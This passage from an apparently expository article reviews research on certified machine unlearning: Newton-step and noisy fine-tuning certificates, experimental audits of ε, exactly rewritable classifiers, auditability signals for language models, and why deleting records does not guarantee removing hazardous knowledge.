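The early proofs apply to simple models. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (2019) starts with linear models whose training loss is strongly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Removing a record moves that point slightly. One step of Newton's method, which uses the slope and curvature of the loss, takes the weights close to the new lowest point. Random noise added to the training loss hides the remaining difference.

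According to *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025), hiding the difference that remains after a single step in high dimensions takes so much noise that it damages the rest of the model, even when only one record is removed. A second step greatly reduces the noise needed. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) also assumes convexity, so that the loss has only one minimum. Its proof might extend to some non-convex losses if the deletion leaves the model near the same minimum, but a neural network's loss generally has many minima.

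As *SoK* notes, methods for such losses typically use noisy fine-tuning. The version by Koloskova and colleagues makes no assumptions about the loss. It first scales the weights down to a maximum length if they exceed it. Each further step trains on retained data, limits the size of the update and adds random noise. Because these limits bound how far apart two models can be, a known amount of noise is enough to make a model trained on the deleted records hard to tell apart from one that wasn't.

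They tested it with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ on networks with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights. The noise ruined the larger network's accuracy at first, but 23 passes of ordinary training through the data brought it to 50% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Retraining from scratch took 30 passes to reach the same accuracy.

Koloskova and colleagues attribute the saving to useful information left over from the original model. The settings they give for one CIFAR-10 run make this doubtful. Each noisy step halves the existing weights, so 30 steps shrink the original ones by a factor of about a billion. The accumulated noise then has a norm of about 40, while the original weights started with a norm of at most 20. Almost nothing of the original model can have survived, so the saving may come mostly from a better starting point.

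Larger models are harder to certify because the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights. The noise for a model with 8 billion weights would be over 600 times as long as for one with 20,000. In another experiment, Koloskova and colleagues avoided this problem by applying unlearning only to a small network attached to a larger pretrained one. The certificate was valid because the larger network had not been trained on the private data. An auditor couldn't use this argument for hazardous biology that a model learned in pretraining.

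Training with differential privacy from the start also gives an unlearning guarantee, but the guarantee weakens as the number of records to be removed grows. If ε is 0.01 for one record, the standard bound for 1,000 records is ε = 10, which gives practically no protection.

### Auditing the value of ε

A proof can contain an error, or a developer can apply it to a model that violates its assumptions. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) therefore tests claims about ε by experiment. In the simplest version, a coin toss decides which of two batches of records goes into the training data. The developer's algorithm trains a model and then unlearns that batch. The auditor sees only the unlearned model and guesses which batch was unlearned.

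If the claim is true with δ = 0, both possible unlearned models are within a factor e^ε of the same reference, and so within e^(2ε) of each other. Her success rate is then at most e^(2ε) / (1 + e^(2ε)). If the true rate is 90%, ε must be at least ln(9)/2, or about 1.1. With more batches, the audit can detect much larger values. The table gives lower bounds on ε, at 95% confidence, for three methods that have no valid proof for these models.

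| Method | Photographs, random forget set | Photographs, forget set from other classes | Shakespeare text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on retained data | 81.5 | 84 | 16.1 |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Newton-style update with noise | 142.5 | 10 | 4.2 |

The last method has the highest bound in the table. It comes with a certificate, but the proof requires a convex loss and the audited networks' loss isn't convex, so the certificate doesn't apply to them. Strictly speaking, the audit covers only claims with δ = 0, whereas most certificates allow a small positive δ.

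The low bounds are less informative. Gradient ascent scored 0.17 on text and about 80 on photographs, so passing on one dataset doesn't guarantee passing on another. For one of Koloskova and colleagues' certified methods, the bound was close to zero even when the claimed ε was 100,000, a value too large to guarantee anything. Either the method removes far more than its proof guarantees, or the audit was too weak to detect what remained. On a problem with a single weight, a method with a proven ε of 10 gave a bound of at most 2.5. Sarmasarkar and colleagues therefore say only that the results don't refute the guarantees claimed for the certified methods.

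The audit also requires a lot of computation. It took at least 60 rounds of training and unlearning for each uncertified method, on small networks. It tests the unlearning algorithm, so a developer could pass the audit and then publish a model without running the algorithm on it.

They might have a reason to do so. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, point out that stricter unlearning usually makes a model less accurate, and that an auditor can't observe ε directly. In their game-theoretic model, the auditor can sometimes inspect less as deletion requests increase, because developers respond with weaker unlearning that is easier to detect. This result assumes that her test gets more powerful as ε grows, but it might not, as shown by the audit that found nothing at an ε of 100,000.

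### Networks with written weights

Another approach is to design models for which exact deletion is easy. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) builds image classifiers with "written" weights. The first layers are fixed filters that people designed before seeing any data. An exact formula calculates the remaining weights from sums over the training records.

With one feature x and a target y, the formula is

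w = (sum of xy) / (sum of x² + λ)

where λ is a constant that keeps the weight small. Take the records (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 7), with λ = 1. The sums are 29 and 14, so w = 29/15, or about 1.93. Deleting the third record subtracts 21 from the first sum and 9 from the second, which gives w = 8/6, or about 1.33. Retraining on the first two records gives exactly the same number.

The full system also labels extra images itself and chooses λ by testing several values. A deletion could change any of these choices, so the method calculates how far the deletion can move each score and rechecks only the choices whose lead is smaller than that. In 2,400 deletion requests on three datasets, the result matched full retraining every time, up to rounding error.

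These models reached only 49% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Replacing the hand-designed filters with a pretrained network raised accuracy to 98%, but the guarantee then didn't cover the network's pretraining data. An attacker who has the versions of a model from before and after exact deletion could also compare them to identify the deleted records, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.98. This matters for published models, because nobody can recall the old version.

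Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove that no score based on a model's outputs can show that an ordinary network has forgotten something. Someone could take any model that passes such a test and add the original model's features to its last hidden layer, connected to the output by weights of zero. The outputs stay the same for every input, so the score does too, but a linear probe can now read everything it could read in the original. The proof applies only to networks with room for the extra features. If an auditor knows that a model is a linear formula applied to known features, enough outputs determine its weights.

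### A signal for the auditor

Some researchers want language model providers to give users evidence of deletion, which Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) call auditability in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*. The provider runs both the original and the unlearned model on a text and calculates how much lower the average log-probability of the text's tokens is under the unlearned model. Unlearning is auditable if this gap clearly separates the texts that users asked to delete from the rest.

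Of the eleven unlearning methods tested, none combined auditability with good forgetting, good general performance and low leakage. Leakage here means that an outsider can tell from the model's answers which texts it has unlearned, and therefore that those texts were once in its training data.

Making unlearning easier to audit also increases leakage. For methods with a weak signal, Tiwary and colleagues strengthened the signal by training the unlearned model further. This increased the distance of an outsider's AUROC from chance from 0.11 to 0.26 for a method called CEU, and from 0.10 to 0.30 for gradient ascent. To hide the signal again, their system drafts every answer with the original model and rejects drafts to which the unlearned model assigns a much lower probability. The distance from chance was then between 0.11 and 0.15 across all the methods.

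This protects users only while the provider keeps both models secret, and the provider still has to run the model that contains the data. Tiwary and colleagues warn that using the method on published weights would carry severe privacy risks.

The signal is also poor evidence that information is gone. It shows that unlearning changed the probabilities of the right texts, but suppression also does this. RMU's separation on the 8-billion-weight model was nearly perfect, with an AUROC of at least 0.97, but experiments on other models have recovered much of what RMU was meant to remove. The audit score is even weaker evidence of removal when a model is trained directly on it, as Tiwary and colleagues do.

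### Removing records without removing knowledge

Even a perfect proof that certain records had no influence on a model doesn't show that the model lacks the harmful information in them, because the retained data may contain it too. Suppose a retained textbook states a fact and an attack recovers it from 60% of reference models. The attack would still work on 60% of models after exact retraining, and a certificate with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 allows it to work on up to 66% of unlearned models. The auditor therefore has to establish separately that the reference model lacks the harmful information.

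The retained data may imply the fact without stating it. If one document gives the date a ship left port and another gives the length of the voyage, a reader can calculate the arrival date even after the record of it is deleted. A capable model may similarly work out a hazardous method from ordinary chemistry and biology.

Koloskova and colleagues draw this distinction. Their guarantee concerns data points, and they treat removing topics from language models as a separate line of work that usually has no formal guarantee. *SoK* mentions certified methods that remove a chosen feature instead of whole records, but these work only if someone can locate the feature in the data.

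Knowledge can also survive in translations. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) made Llama 3 unlearn facts about TOFU's fictitious authors in English. The model then passed TOFU's test of forgetting in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Roman letters, but failed it in Hindi script. They used approximate unlearning rather than exact removal of records, but a developer who deletes only English documents could leave the same gap.

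### Imperfect filters

Filtering the training data in advance avoids the need to unlearn the records it catches, but the records it misses remain a risk. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effect of deleting from a partial list using backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a network give an attacker's chosen answer. They planted triggers in 1% of the training images, then retrained without a known tenth of the altered images. The triggers still worked 76% to 99.9% of the time, almost exactly as often as before. Attackers design backdoors to be learnable from few examples, so ordinary facts may need more repetition, but even exact deletion can't make up for an incomplete list.

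An auditor can estimate how much a filter missed by checking a random sample of the retained documents. If she reads 3,000 and finds nothing hazardous, she can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of the collection is hazardous. In a collection of 100 million, that could still be 100,000 documents. Hazards that emerge only from combining several harmless papers are also difficult for her to recognise. The evidence that filtered models resist long relearning is therefore valuable, because it comes from testing the result of the filtering directly.

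### What an outside auditor must be shown

Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computation, which would let a developer prove that a stated algorithm ran on stated data. They acknowledge that this isn't enough, because a developer could find forged batches first and then actually train on them. The auditor would also need evidence of where the data came from. She could make forging harder by choosing the random order of the data after the developer has committed to a dataset.

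To support a claim that a model never learned from certain hazardous material, the developer would have to show her at least:

- the complete training data and its origin, including any text that another model wrote, since a model that knows the hazard could pass it on;
- the rule that decided what to exclude, with an estimate of what it missed;
- the starting weights, because a pretrained model brings along whatever its own data taught it;
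- proof that the stated procedure, run on that data from those weights, produced the exact file that the developer plans to publish.

Thudi and colleagues expect such checks to be too expensive for ordinary users and suggest that a trusted regulator could carry them out. The regulator would need access to the hazardous documents, or a reliable description of them, to judge whether the exclusion rule was adequate.
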